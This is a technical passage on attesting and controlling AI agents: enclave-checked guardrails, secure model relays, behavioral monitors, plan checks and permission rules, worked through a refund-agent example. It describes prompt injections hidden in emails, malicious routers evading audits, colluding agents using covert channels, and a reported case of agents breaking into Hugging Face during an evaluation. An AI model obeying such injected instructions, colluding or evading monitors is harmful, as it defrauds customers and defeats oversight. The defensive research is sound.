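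The timing tests covered two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, checked conversations from the ToxicChat dataset. Loki, a program that extracts factual claims and looks them up on the web, checked answers to questions from FacTool-KBQA.

| Operation | With the enclave | Without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
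| Response, ToxicChat | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Response, FacTool-KBQA | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |
| Producing the attestation | 98 ms | – | – |
| Verifying it | 5 ms | – | – |

Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, though the four increases in the table average about 30%. The timings also vary widely (the 2,828 ms figure has a spread of ±1,663 ms), so the second digit of either average means little. Jin and colleagues attribute the overhead to encryption and to the proxies that carry the enclave's network traffic. The attestation itself accounts for little of the wait. Another tenth of a second makes no practical difference to a customer waiting two or three seconds for a reply about a refund.

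The cost is a more serious concern. The enclave ran on an AWS machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small machine that can run OpenClaw without an enclave. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. The enclave needs the larger machine because its whole software system has to fit in memory. A retailer whose agent already runs on a large server would see a smaller increase.

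The proof also doesn't cover the model. The agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside API, and what runs behind that API is outside the enclave. The measured code shows which API the agent calls and can check that it has reached the genuine one. Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to trust the API.

The same limit applies to one of the guardrails, Llama Guard, which the prototype reached through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to model providers. The attestation shows that the enclave requested a Llama Guard verdict from OpenRouter and applied the answer, but not that Llama Guard produced it. Running the classifier inside the enclave would fix this, but it would need much more memory, which is already the main reason for the high cost.

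A guardrail can run and still misclassify content. In these tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and jailbreak it. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

They also put a working bot on the messaging service Telegram, and anyone chatting with it can request an attestation. In this version, the signed data covers the response but not the question. A user can confirm that the guardrail checked the words "No, do not invest," but not which investment the bot was asked about. This omission would be serious for a payment provider because approval of one refund could pass as approval of another. The general design avoids this by hashing the input and output together.

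### The connection to the model

Many agents reach their model through an API router, such as OpenRouter, which offers several providers' models behind one address and one bill. The router decrypts each request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider, so it can read and change everything that passes through. Xie and colleagues describe four attacks by a malicious router. It can rewrite a tool call returned by the model, or replace the name of a software package with that of a malicious lookalike. It can also make these changes only when a chosen keyword or tool appears, so that an auditor's tests find nothing. Finally, it can copy any passwords in the traffic without changing anything. For the support agent, a rewritten tool call could turn a $180 refund to the customer into a $480 refund to someone else, still within the $500 limit.

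The proposed remedy is to use an enclave to run the part of the router that handles decrypted text. Login checks, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the ordinary host, which never sees the text. A small program on the client's side compares the enclave's measurement with the expected value, checks the nonce and the connection certificate, and only then sends the request. This order matters because some existing products let the client verify the enclave only after receiving a response, by which time a malicious router would already have the customer's data. The list of providers that the enclave may contact is part of the measured image. The host can choose a provider from the list by name but can't supply an address.

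All four attacks worked against an ordinary router and failed against this one. The relay added a median of 5.7 ms to a small request, compared with 3.7 ms for the same relay without an enclave. Opening a verified session took another 12 ms. For a 4-megabyte request, the relay added 183 ms.

The code that handles decrypted text is only 851 lines long, short enough for a client to realistically read. To test this, Xie and colleagues planted ten security faults in the code and asked two AI coding tools to find them. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. They treat this small pilot as a sign that the code is reviewable but don't claim that such a review is complete.

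The relay secures only the connection between the agent and the provider. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are trustworthy. If the provider substitutes a cheaper model or introduces a bug like those in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, the relay will deliver the worse answers unchanged. The enclave checks the provider's certificate as a web browser does, which confirms that it has reached the provider's address but not what is running there. An agent that calls the provider directly over an encrypted connection gains little from such a relay because it doesn't use a router.

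Another party can verify the model itself only if the provider runs it in a TEE and publishes reference values for the serving software. Some services already do this, and their clients can check the serving software before sending a prompt, but Xie and colleagues note that this limits clients to the models those services host. They also suggest chaining the two approaches, so that a relay forwards requests only to another enclave with an approved measurement, but their prototype doesn't do this yet. A retailer that wants a particular commercial model will therefore often have signed evidence about everything on its own side but have to rely on a contract for the model.

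### A shared record for agents

Proof-of-Guardrail and the attested relay produce evidence in different formats, and a payment provider with thousands of business customers can't write a new program to check each format. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is intended to provide a common record. OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. OPAQUE introduced TRACE in June 2026 and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026), which announced on August 25 that it would provide vendor-neutral governance. The first announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition.

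The *TRACE v0.1* specification puts its claims in a single Entity Attestation Token. Its sample record, for a payment-processing agent, has the following main fields.

| Field | What it holds in the sample |
|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's workload identity |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | Type of TEE (AMD's SEV-SNP) and its measurement |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, and whether the system enforced them |
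| Data class | "Confidential" |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the tool calls, and their number (three) |
| Build provenance | Who built the software, and a hash of it |
| Appraisal | The verifier's conclusion, its address and the policy it applied |
| Transparency | Link to an entry in a public, append-only registry |

A recipient can check the record without contacting its issuer. Version 0.1 supports TEEs from Intel and AMD, Nvidia's H100 graphics processor and OPAQUE's own platform. The developers label it a preview and warn that later versions may be incompatible. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software package in its first ten weeks. That suggests interest, but it's a poor measure of how many companies use TRACE, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

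Claims in the same signed record can differ in reliability. The TEE's measurement comes from the hardware. The sample names a Claude model, so for an agent that uses Anthropic's API, the hash of the weights would have to come from Anthropic. The data class is a label somebody chose. A payment provider reading the record would need to know who measured or asserted each field.

The sample has no separate fields for some facts that matter for a refund, including the system prompt, the agent's memory and its network routes. The retailer could cover the prompt by including it in the measured image, but the network routes would still need a live test. OPAQUE raises a related concern in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, arguing that written policies and sandbox settings don't by themselves prove which controls stayed in force. The company refers to the July incident in which OpenAI's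 agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Unlike the other fields, the tool transcript describes what the agent has done. It can help an auditor check in November what the agent did in June, if the retailer has kept the full list of calls to compare with the hash. For a decision about the next refund, the transcript covers only earlier calls.

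## How can an agent's conduct be verified while it runs?

Even when its hashes match, the support agent can still obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a customer's email, such as one to refund $480 to another card. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) traces the problem to attribution confusion, meaning that an agent can't reliably tell its user's instructions from malicious ones embedded in the data it reads. Some schemes therefore verify the agent's actions as well as its components.

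### Comparing behavior with a constraint profile

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose "behavioral attestation" in *Attestation is All You Need* and build a system for it called AEGIS. It protects high-performance computing clusters, where many scientists share storage, temporary folders and a scheduler (Slurm) that assigns jobs to machines. An agent on such a cluster works with its user's credentials, so an attacker who hijacks it through a poisoned data file can access everything the user can open. The attacker can then smuggle data out in the agent's encrypted requests to its model provider, which the network has to allow.

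Before a job starts, AEGIS needs a constraint profile, which lists what the agent may do in five areas:

- data: which files it may read or change, and how much
- network: which addresses it may contact, and how much it may send
- tools: which programs it may run
- execution: how long it may run, with how much memory and on which machines
- data flow: which projects' data it must keep apart, and whether it may exchange data with other agents

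The user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number so nobody can substitute a more permissive one.

A collector on each machine then observes six system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel to open, read and write files, connect to an address, send data, and start a program. Every second by default, the collector signs a bundle containing the agent's accesses, its data volumes and a hash of its process state, and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also compares agents with one another, and raises an alert about a possible covert channel if one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards.

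AEGIS bases its response on the severity of the violation. It throttles the agent's processor and memory use for a minor violation, revokes access to shared files for a moderate one, and suspends the job for a severe one. After a critical violation, it terminates the job and revokes the credentials.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks on a 256-core server. One hid instructions in a shared data file, one left them in a temporary folder that another user's agent would read, and one used a compromised tool. In the fourth, an agent left data in a shared location for a cooperating agent to send out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The delay mostly reflects the test design, because the attacks began halfway through a one-second reporting interval. It was 50 milliseconds with a 100-millisecond interval and 5 seconds with a 10-second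 interval.

Between 50 and 519 bytes leaked before detection, which is very little scientific data but enough for a password or an access key. A fraudulent refund could go through in half a second, so AEGIS might report the theft only after the money had gone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system limits an attack after its first step but doesn't prevent that step.

The monitoring added little overhead. The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time at the one-second setting. Programs that only opened files ran 24% slower and those that only read files ran 28% slower, but ordinary jobs spend much less of their time on these operations. In a separate test harness, the overhead for a mixed workload rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4.0% with 500.

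Li and colleagues also ran simpler defenses on the same attack traces. Network filtering for sensitive data, file auditing and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four attacks, and analyzing each agent's behavior separately detected none. AEGIS raised no false alarms on six legitimate workflows, but these contained only 42 actions. If those actions were a random sample of normal work, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 7% per action.

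An ablation test, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, gives less favourable results. Li and colleagues report that constraints alone detected three of the four attacks, and that adding signatures of known injection text caught the fourth. Removing any one of the volume limits, the sensitive-file check or the comparison between agents also left one attack undetected, and a profile that listed only permitted file paths caught none. The signatures were needed to detect the compromised tool, but Li and colleagues had written its hidden instructions themselves, and a signature database will do worse against new wording. On the real server, though, the compromised tool also broke the rules on sensitive files and outgoing data, so signatures may matter less in practice than the ablation suggests.

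Which violations AEGIS can detect depends on the profile. Li and colleagues say that an action the profile fails to cover isn't a violation, and that high-assurance sites still need people to review profiles. For the support agent, a reasonable profile would allow connections to the payment service. At the level of system calls, a $180 refund to the customer and a $480 refund to a thief look almost the same, since each is an encrypted message of a few hundred bytes to an approved address. AEGIS would classify both as compliant, so catching the second requires a check that can read the tool call.

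### Is this attestation or signed monitoring?

AEGIS has most of what attestation needs. In Birkholz and colleagues' terms, the collector is the attester, the signed telemetry bundles are evidence, and the constraint profile takes the place of reference values. The verifier also sends random challenges so that a machine can't delay its reports.

How far AEGIS's reports can be trusted depends on who could forge them. A TPM's quote can expose a tampered kernel, but Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, collector and scheduler are all trustworthy. Their design protects the reports from a hijacked agent without administrator rights, the threat they had in mind. However, an intruder who controls the kernel, or a dishonest operator, could hide events from the collector. An outside party such as a payment provider therefore gets signed monitoring reports, but must still trust the operator and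 the kernel for those reports to be complete.

If the retailer measured the collector at boot and kept its signing key in a TPM, the provider could verify that an approved monitor had produced the log. The provider would still need to see the profile to know what counts as "compliant".

Even with a hardware key, a clean report on the agent's last second doesn't cover the next refund, because the agent may read the malicious email a moment later. TRACE's record of past tool calls has the same limit.

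In 2004, Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed attesting to higher-level properties of a program as well as its code, and in 2009 Kil and colleagues argued that attestation should cover a running system's changing properties. Li and colleagues call behavioral attestation fundamentally new, which is hard to accept given their own account of this earlier work. AEGIS applies behavioral attestation to an AI agent's actions, judges them against limits drawn from the agent's task, and compares agents across a cluster. This comparison caught an attack in which each agent looked harmless by itself.

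### Checking each call against a plan

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) puts the monitor inside a TEE, where it checks each tool call before the tool runs. KNOX is a regulatory sandbox, an isolated environment where a company can show regulators how a model behaves before releasing it. Regulators shouldn't have to trust the company, which doesn't want to hand over its model. The prototype runs on Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU, which protect the model's weights while producing evidence that several regulators can check independently.

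The design splits the agent in two. A planner receives only the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data, and writes an ordered list of the tool calls the task requires. An executor then carries out the task and reads whatever the tools return. The monitor hashes each call the executor proposes and compares the result with the hash of the next call on the list. If the tool, its parameters or its position differs, the monitor blocks the call.

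Suppose a member of staff tells the support agent to refund $180 for order 4471 to the original card and then email a confirmation. The planner lists those two calls. The executor then reads the customer's email, follows an instruction hidden in it and proposes a $480 refund to another card. The hash of the proposed call differs from the hash of the planned one, so the refund doesn't happen, even if the monitor doesn't recognize the email as an attack.

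KNOX also derives a list of the system calls, file paths and resources that the planned tools need, and has the kernel block everything else. If the plan has no terminal command, the task therefore can't start another program unless one of its tools needs to. A language model judges whether each disclosure of personal data complies with European data-protection law or US health-privacy law. The monitor can also stop the run on a timeout or an outside signal.

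The prototype produces seven kinds of signed statement.

| What KNOX signs | What a verifier may conclude |
|---|---|
| The plan | It came from the user's prompt alone, and the allowed system calls are those its tools need |
| A model's output | The claimed model produced it from the recorded input |
| A monitor decision | The monitor applied every relevant rule before the action, and the tool ran only if all of them passed |
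| A regulatory judgment | The named judge model gave this answer; the answer may still be wrong |
| An interruption | The run stopped at this point, and the pending action had no effect |
| A division of work | These sub-agents received these plans, and no others took part |
| The whole execution record | The protected machine ran exactly this sequence, with nothing missing, reordered or altered |

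The last statement supports the rest. Each entry's hash feeds into the next, much like the measurements in a TPM register. One hardware signature covers the end of the chain and certifies the key, created inside the TEE, that signed the individual entries. A payment provider could use such a record to check that the refund it received was the one in the plan. The term "attestation" fits this design much better than it fits AEGIS.

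The hardware signature covers what the protected machine loaded at launch. Duddu and colleagues concede that the signature alone can't verify that the kernel installed the filters for a particular prompt. They propose closing this gap by extending one of TDX's runtime registers with the filters. Until that is done, their claim that a verifier can confirm that the kernel enforces a network ban seems too strong.

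Duddu and colleagues tested three open-weight executor models on 400 cases covering 40 sets of tools, such as Gmail and Slack, which returned placeholder responses. The comparison with the plan blocked every unauthorized tool call and allowed every legitimate one. Exact matching should do this, so the result confirms that the code works but is little evidence of how useful the agent would be. On a set of 100 unauthorized system calls, the monitor alone stopped 74%, because it has no access to what a tool does internally, and the kernel filters stopped the rest. The judge model was less reliable. Depending on the executor, it blocked between 82% and 100% of the unlawful disclosures and allowed between 90% and 96% of the lawful ones.

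KNOX added less than 1% to the running time, including about 4 milliseconds for the hardware signature. That figure excludes the overhead of running the models in a TEE, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at under 7% from other benchmarks.

For a working support desk, writing the plan is the harder problem. If the instruction is "handle ticket 4471," the planner can't determine the refund amount, or even whether the customer wants a refund, until someone reads the ticket. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task data dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds. They classified 44% of the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office work with simulated tools, as data dependent. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX will block some harmless deviations, since regulators can treat the share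 of blocked actions as a test result, but at a retailer those blocks would delay customers' refunds.

### Permissions that fall with what the agent reads

An older rule doesn't require a plan. It comes from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by K. J. Biba for the US Air Force. Under its low-water-mark policy, every program and every piece of data has an integrity level, which stands for how far the system can rely on it. When a program reads something less reliable than itself, it drops to that level. In the notation of lecture slides from Purdue University, after a program s reads an object o,

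new i(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

where i is the integrity level. The program can keep running, but it can no longer do things that require a higher level. In the version on the slides, anything it then writes to drops in the same way.

For the support agent, the retailer might assign level 3 to its own prompt and order database, level 2 to return forms from logged-in customers, and level 0 to email, which anyone can send. The refund tool requires level 2, and drafting a reply for staff to review requires level 0. A customer reports the broken $180 coffee grinder on a return form and mentions that the courier's damage report is in the support inbox.

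| What the agent reads | Level of the source | Agent's level afterwards | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved prompt | 3 | 3 | Available |
| Order record | 3 | 3 | Available |
| Return form | 2 | 2 | Available |
| Email claiming to be from the courier | 0 | 0 | Refused |
| Order record again | 3 | 0 | Refused |

The agent loses its refund tool when it opens the email, whether or not the email contains an attack. Reading the order record again doesn't restore the tool, because the email is still in the model's context and can still influence its decisions. The agent can draft a reply and recommend the refund, but a staff member has to issue it. The rule works without anyone detecting the hidden instruction, so it is useful against new attacks.

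Several recent agent systems use information-flow control, which applies the same rule to individual pieces of data through labels that travel with them. The labels have to survive processing, or an attacker could hide an instruction's untrusted source by having the agent rewrite it. *SPA* (2026) treats a summary of a low-integrity email as low-integrity too, and rejects a tool call if any argument is insufficiently trusted. *ClawMMU* (2026) extends the rule to memory. If the support agent saves a note after reading the courier's email, the note gets the lowest authority of anything that went into it, and only the owner can raise that authority. An agent that reads the note three weeks later loses the refund tool again.

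Labels can also protect secrets. Costa and colleagues label each piece of data with the set of people who may read it, and anything derived from two pieces may be read only by people in both sets. If the customer and the support staff may read the order record, and the customer, the staff and the courier may read the damage report, a message that draws on both can go only to the customer and the staff. This would stop a hijacked agent from sending the order record to the courier, or to someone posing as the courier.

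The rule's main weakness is that agents spend most of their time reading things other people wrote. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) discusses agents that work by looking at a screen, where trusted and untrusted text appear side by side. Treating the whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless. A support agent that receives all its requests by email would likewise lose its refund tool at the start of every session.

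Costa and colleagues measured the loss on AgentDojo. Against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, now an old model, 152 injections succeeded. Enforcing label-based policies reduced that number to zero, but it also cut the share of banking tasks the agent completed from 98.8% to 37.5%. In one typical failure, reading a file lowered the agent's integrity label, so it could no longer schedule the payment that the file described. The perfect security result was partly due to the setup, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. A company labeling its own data wouldn't know in advance where attacks will come from.

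*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. Even without any policy, all four models resisted every standard attack. To simulate successful attacks, Zhou and colleagues made the part of the agent that read the malicious text carry out the attacker's instructions directly. The policy lowered the agent's privilege to that of whatever it had read.

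| Model | Attacks stopped, no policy | Attacks stopped, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Each figure is out of 735 runs. The policy stopped every attack, even though the model had already complied with them. It also reduced the number of completed tasks by between a third and 44%, so better models haven't removed the trade-off between security and task completion.

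### Getting the refund tool back safely

Designers can recover some of this work by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents. When a task depends on those contents, the planning model can query a second, quarantined model that has no tools. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 37.5% for the ordinary agent.

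Restricting the quarantined model's answers would also help. If the model can answer only yes or no, an attacker can influence that one bit but can't pass on an instruction. Costa and colleagues describe this feature but left it out of the version they tested. For the grinder, the planning model could ask whether the email reports damage in transit, then take the amount and card number from the order record. An attacker could still get a yes by lying about the damage, as a dishonest customer could with a human clerk, but couldn't change the amount or redirect the money. The retailer would have to be willing to issue a refund based on one untrusted bit.

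Another option is to ask a person. *PerMIT* (2026) lets a value derived from untrusted data reach a sensitive action only after the user confirms that exact value. However, its policy doesn't tie the confirmed value to a task, a purpose or a complete set of arguments. For refunds, staff would need to approve the amount, order and card together. Otherwise, their approval of "$180" could be used for a $180 payment to the wrong card.

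All these systems rely on someone labeling the sources correctly, just as AEGIS relies on its profile. *Kairos* (2026) requires its policy to declare trusted sources in advance and treats everything else as untrusted, which is the safer default. *APPA* (2026) relies on trusted components that include the declared tool descriptions and the programs that clean untrusted data. Mistakes in any of these can be easy to miss. The retailer gave its order database level 3 because its own staff maintain it, but order records often include delivery instructions typed by customers. If an attacker hides an instruction there, it reaches the agent at level 3, with the refund tool still available.

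## How is a verification result turned into permissions?

When the support agent asks to refund $180, the retailer's refund system may have a signed result about the host, hashes of the prompt and tools, a live network test, and a record of what the agent has read. It still needs a rule that combines these with the details of the refund and returns one answer.

### The mapping and its properties

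The rule is a function

decision = f(s, d, a)

where s is the agent's verified state, d is the authority that a person or company has delegated to it, and a is the requested action with its arguments. The function has four possible answers, listed here from least to most freedom for the agent: refuse, ask a person, allow with limits, and allow. A limit might be a smaller amount of money or a customer record with some fields hidden.

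The function needs the arguments because a $5 refund to the original card and a $480 refund to a new card use the same tool. Judging each request as it arrives also means nobody has to predict what the agent will do. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security research, proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. An enforcement point only has to recognize a forbidden request and refuse it, so the survey's conclusion that fixed permissions can't secure agents seems too strong. Its stronger objection is that a rule applied to one request at a time will miss a harmless-looking request that prepares the way for a harmful one.

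Whatever rule the retailer chooses, better evidence should never reduce the agent's authority. In symbols, if every fact in s′ is at least as good as the same fact in s, then f(s′, d, a) ≥ f(s, d, a). This requirement is easy to break by mistake. Suppose the refund system refuses refunds when the kernel is out of date, but asks a member of staff when it has no report on the kernel. An operator with an old kernel could then give the agent more authority by switching the report off.

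The remedy is to count missing evidence, expired results and evidence that the verifier can't interpret as failures. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose a layer of control software for agents that also denies by default when information is incomplete or rules conflict. The retailer can still send an unreachable verifier to the IT staff and a wrong prompt hash to the security team, but the agent should have the same tools in both cases.

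Finally, a delegate should never have more authority than its delegator. Suppose a junior employee who may approve refunds of up to $200 tells the agent to refund $350. The agent's own ceiling is $500, and its state is good enough for that amount. The limit that applies is

min($200, $500, $500) = $200

so the enforcement point refuses. Without this rule, the employee could use the agent to do something that the retailer doesn't let her do herself, a fault that security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The same rule applies between agents. If a support agent with an altered prompt passes its refund to a payments agent in perfect condition, the support agent's state still has to limit the refund. The enforcement point therefore needs to know who delegated what. Sharma and Shah want every delegation to be explicit and revocable, with a purpose and an expiry date, and every action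 to be attributable to both the agent and the delegator.

### Conditions, minimums and weighted sums

Suppose the verifier scores the host at 1.0, the model at 1.0 and the prompt at 0, because someone has altered it. The retailer weights the three facts at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and requires a total of 0.65. The agent's score is

0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

and the refund goes through. If the retailer uses the minimum instead, the score is min(1.0, 1.0, 0) = 0, and the agent fails any threshold above zero.

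Different weights would only change which failures don't block the action. If a fact with weight wᵢ fails completely and the others are perfect, the sum is 1 − wᵢ. That is below the threshold θ, and so blocks the action, only if wᵢ > 1 − θ. With a threshold of 0.65, a fact needs a weight above 0.35, so only a failed host check can block a refund by itself. Raising the threshold above 0.7 would let a failure of any of the three facts block it, but if each fact simply passes or fails, the sum is then just a complicated way of requiring all three. With ten equally weighted facts, the threshold would have to be above 0.9 for any single failure to block the action.

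A weighted sum makes sense when one fact can make up for another, as with several weak signs that an order is fraudulent. It is a poor fit for an agent's runtime state, because a well-patched host doesn't make up for an attacker's prompt.

Multiplying the scores also gives 0 for the altered prompt, but checking more facts can lower the result. One score of 0.9 gives 0.9, whereas five give 0.59. If the system leaves out facts it has no evidence for, an operator can raise the product by supplying less evidence. Counting missing facts as 0 removes that incentive.

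Taking the minimum score has weaknesses too. It needs a common scale, and it's hard to say what a score of 0.8 means for both a kernel and a prompt. It also lets every fact restrict every action, so a broken guardrail would stop the agent from drafting replies that staff will read anyway.

Required conditions avoid this by giving each action its own list of facts. The enforcement point allows action a only if vᵢ ≥ tᵢ(a) for every fact i on that action's list, where vᵢ is the verified value and tᵢ(a) is the lowest value accepted for the action. The minimum is the special case in which every action has the same list and every fact has the same threshold. Separate lists take longer to write, but when an action is refused, staff get a reason they can act on, such as "prompt hash not approved", instead of a score such as 0.62.

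### Graded results from the IETF

A payment provider that writes such conditions may receive evidence from several kinds of hardware, and it needs the verifiers' conclusions in a common form. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, propose one in an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft known as AR4SI. A verifier can report on eight aspects of a system:

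- its configuration
- the software loaded into memory
- the file system
- the hardware and firmware
- the identity of the particular machine
- whether outside software can read its memory
- whether it encrypts stored secrets
- where its data comes from

For each aspect, the verifier reports one whole number, which falls into one of four tiers.

| Tier | Standard values | Meaning | Example, for loaded software |
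|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | The verifier reaches no conclusion | 0: not enough evidence |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier supports this aspect | 2: only approved files, during and after boot |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier has a concern | 32: recognized files, some with known bugs; 33: unrecognized files |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The system is untrustworthy in this respect | 96: files that the verifier rejects |

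Other negative numbers are for reasons outside the standard. If several values apply, the verifier must choose one from the worst tier, so approved files can't offset a rejected one. A relying party should treat 0 the same as no claim.

An edited prompt whose hash isn't on any list is an unrecognized file, so a verifier could reasonably report 33 for it. That value is only a warning, but the edit may be the change the retailer most wants to catch. If the refund system accepts all warnings so that a delayed security patch doesn't stop all refunds, it would also accept the edited prompt. The retailer therefore has to write its conditions for individual values, accepting 32 but not 33.

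Voit and colleagues also suggest how a relying party can use the results. It first discards any claims that the hardware couldn't support. For example, a TPM alone can't keep other software from reading the agent's memory, so the relying party discards a claim of memory protection from a system that has only a TPM. It then admits the system if every mandatory claim is affirming and no disqualifying claim is contraindicated. It can also connect the system to a particular part of its service or limit the rate of requests. A payment provider, for instance, could offer one connection for looking up payments and another, with stricter conditions, for making refunds.

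If a claim is disqualifying but not mandatory, an operator can get around this procedure by withholding evidence. Suppose the retailer treats the file system claim this way. It would refuse a host with rejected files but admit a host that sends no evidence about its files, which rewards the operator for hiding them. The retailer can prevent this by making every claim that matters mandatory.

A companion draft by Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026), *EAT Attestation Results*, puts the numbers into a signed message and adds an overall status, which cannot be better than the worst claim. In one of its examples, the machine's identity and hardware both score 2 and its loaded software scores 96, so the status is "contraindicated". This is the minimum rule again, but it covers only the claims the verifier made. In another example, one part of a device gets the status "affirming" based on a single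 claim about its identity. Fossati and colleagues explain that the verifier may have no reference values for the software in that part, and that the relying party then has to complete the appraisal. A refund system that reads only the overall status would treat software the verifier had not appraised as if it had passed.

AR4SI was designed for devices in general and has no standard claim for an agent's model, network routes or session history. Its claim about data sources comes closest to session history, but any data from an unattested source results in a warning, and that includes every customer email. The draft allows additional claims, so companies that use agents could agree on some of their own.

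AR4SI is not yet a standard. A 2025 version by Voit and colleagues expired in February 2026, and the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* page now lists version 11 as a working-group document. Three open-source verifiers (Veraison, CoCo Trustee and Keylime) have already adopted the message format, according to slides from an IETF meeting in Bangkok. Relying parties may adopt it more slowly. Novak (2026) points out that each of them has to understand these formats, run its own appraisal policy and trust the verifiers.

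### Rating the action

The conditions for an action should depend on how much harm it could do. Shi and colleagues rate this with the formula

R = max(r_conf, r_rev, r_scope)

where r_conf stands for the confidentiality of the data involved, r_rev for how hard the action is to reverse, and r_scope for how far its effects could spread. They deliberately leave out how likely the harm is. A refund might score 0.1 for confidentiality, 0.8 for irreversibility and 0.1 for scope. The average would be 0.33, which makes it look fairly safe, but the maximum is 0.8. Taking the maximum risk has the same purpose as taking the minimum over the evidence, since in both cases good values can't hide a bad one.

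Shi and colleagues then divide a trust score by the risk. The trust score is the product of factors such as the reliability of what the agent has read, the model's certainty and the trustworthiness of the tool. The system allows the action if the result is above an upper threshold, asks the user if it is between the upper and lower thresholds, and refuses if it is below the lower one.

They work through two cases. In December 2025, services such as WeChat and Alipay reportedly froze users' accounts because an agent built into the Doubao AI phone tapped the screen at inhuman speed while trying to buy tickets. Shi and colleagues set the trust at 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the risk at 0.9. The ratio of trust to risk is 0.2, far below their threshold of 1.2, so the system blocks the rapid taps. However, even perfect trust would give only 1.0 / 0.9 = 1.11, which is still below the threshold. The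 agent couldn't have acted alone at any speed, so the example doesn't show that the formula separates safe from unsafe tapping.

In the other case, an advertisement on a web page contains hidden text that tells the agent to transfer money. The trust is 0.09 × 0.3 = 0.027, the risk is 1.0 and the threshold is 1.5. Under the paper's rule, the agent should refuse when the ratio of trust to risk is this low, but the system it describes warns the user and asks whether to proceed. A user who confirms prompts out of habit would lose the money.

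Shi and colleagues chose the inputs to both calculations by hand, so the calculations are illustrations rather than tests. One input, the model's uncertainty, is also questionable because a hijacked model can be entirely certain about the attacker's instruction. They acknowledge that measuring uncertainty in a way attackers can't fake is still an open problem. The risk formula is useful without the ratio because a retailer can compare an action's risk directly with the agent's permission level.

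### A permission table for the support agent

Suppose the retailer uses four permission levels, numbered 0 to 3. Their conditions are based on the ten facts identified earlier: the model, prompt, tools, guardrails, memory, kernel, container, network routes, payment credential and session history. The agent gets the highest level whose conditions it meets.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 3 | All ten facts pass, and a TPM or TEE has signed the evidence about the host |
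| 2 | As for level 3, but the kernel and container may have known flaws that the retailer has accepted until the next patch |
| 1 | As for level 2, but the guardrails, memory and session history may fail or be unknown |
| 0 | Anything else, including no current result |

These four lines assign a level to all 1,048,576 possible combinations of ten facts with four tiers each. The retailer still has to define what counts as a pass. Memory passes if the session started without any, and session history passes if the agent has read nothing less reliable than a return form from a logged-in customer. The evidence is weakest for the model. If the retailer required signed evidence from the provider, an agent using an ordinary commercial API would stay at level 0. The retailer might instead accept the model's name and its answers to the daily test questions.

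The retailer also rates each action from 0 to 3 for confidentiality (C), irreversibility (I) and scope (S), and the highest of the three ratings is the action's risk. If the agent's level is at least as high as the risk, the enforcement point allows the action. If the level is one below the risk, the enforcement point allows a safer version of the action or, if there isn't one, asks a person. If the level is any lower, the enforcement point refuses the action.

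| Action | C, I, S | Risk | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply from the customer's message | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read this customer's order record | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | Refuse | Allow, with address and card details hidden | Allow | Allow |
| Send a reply to the customer | 1, 2, 0 | 2 | Refuse | Ask | Allow | Allow |
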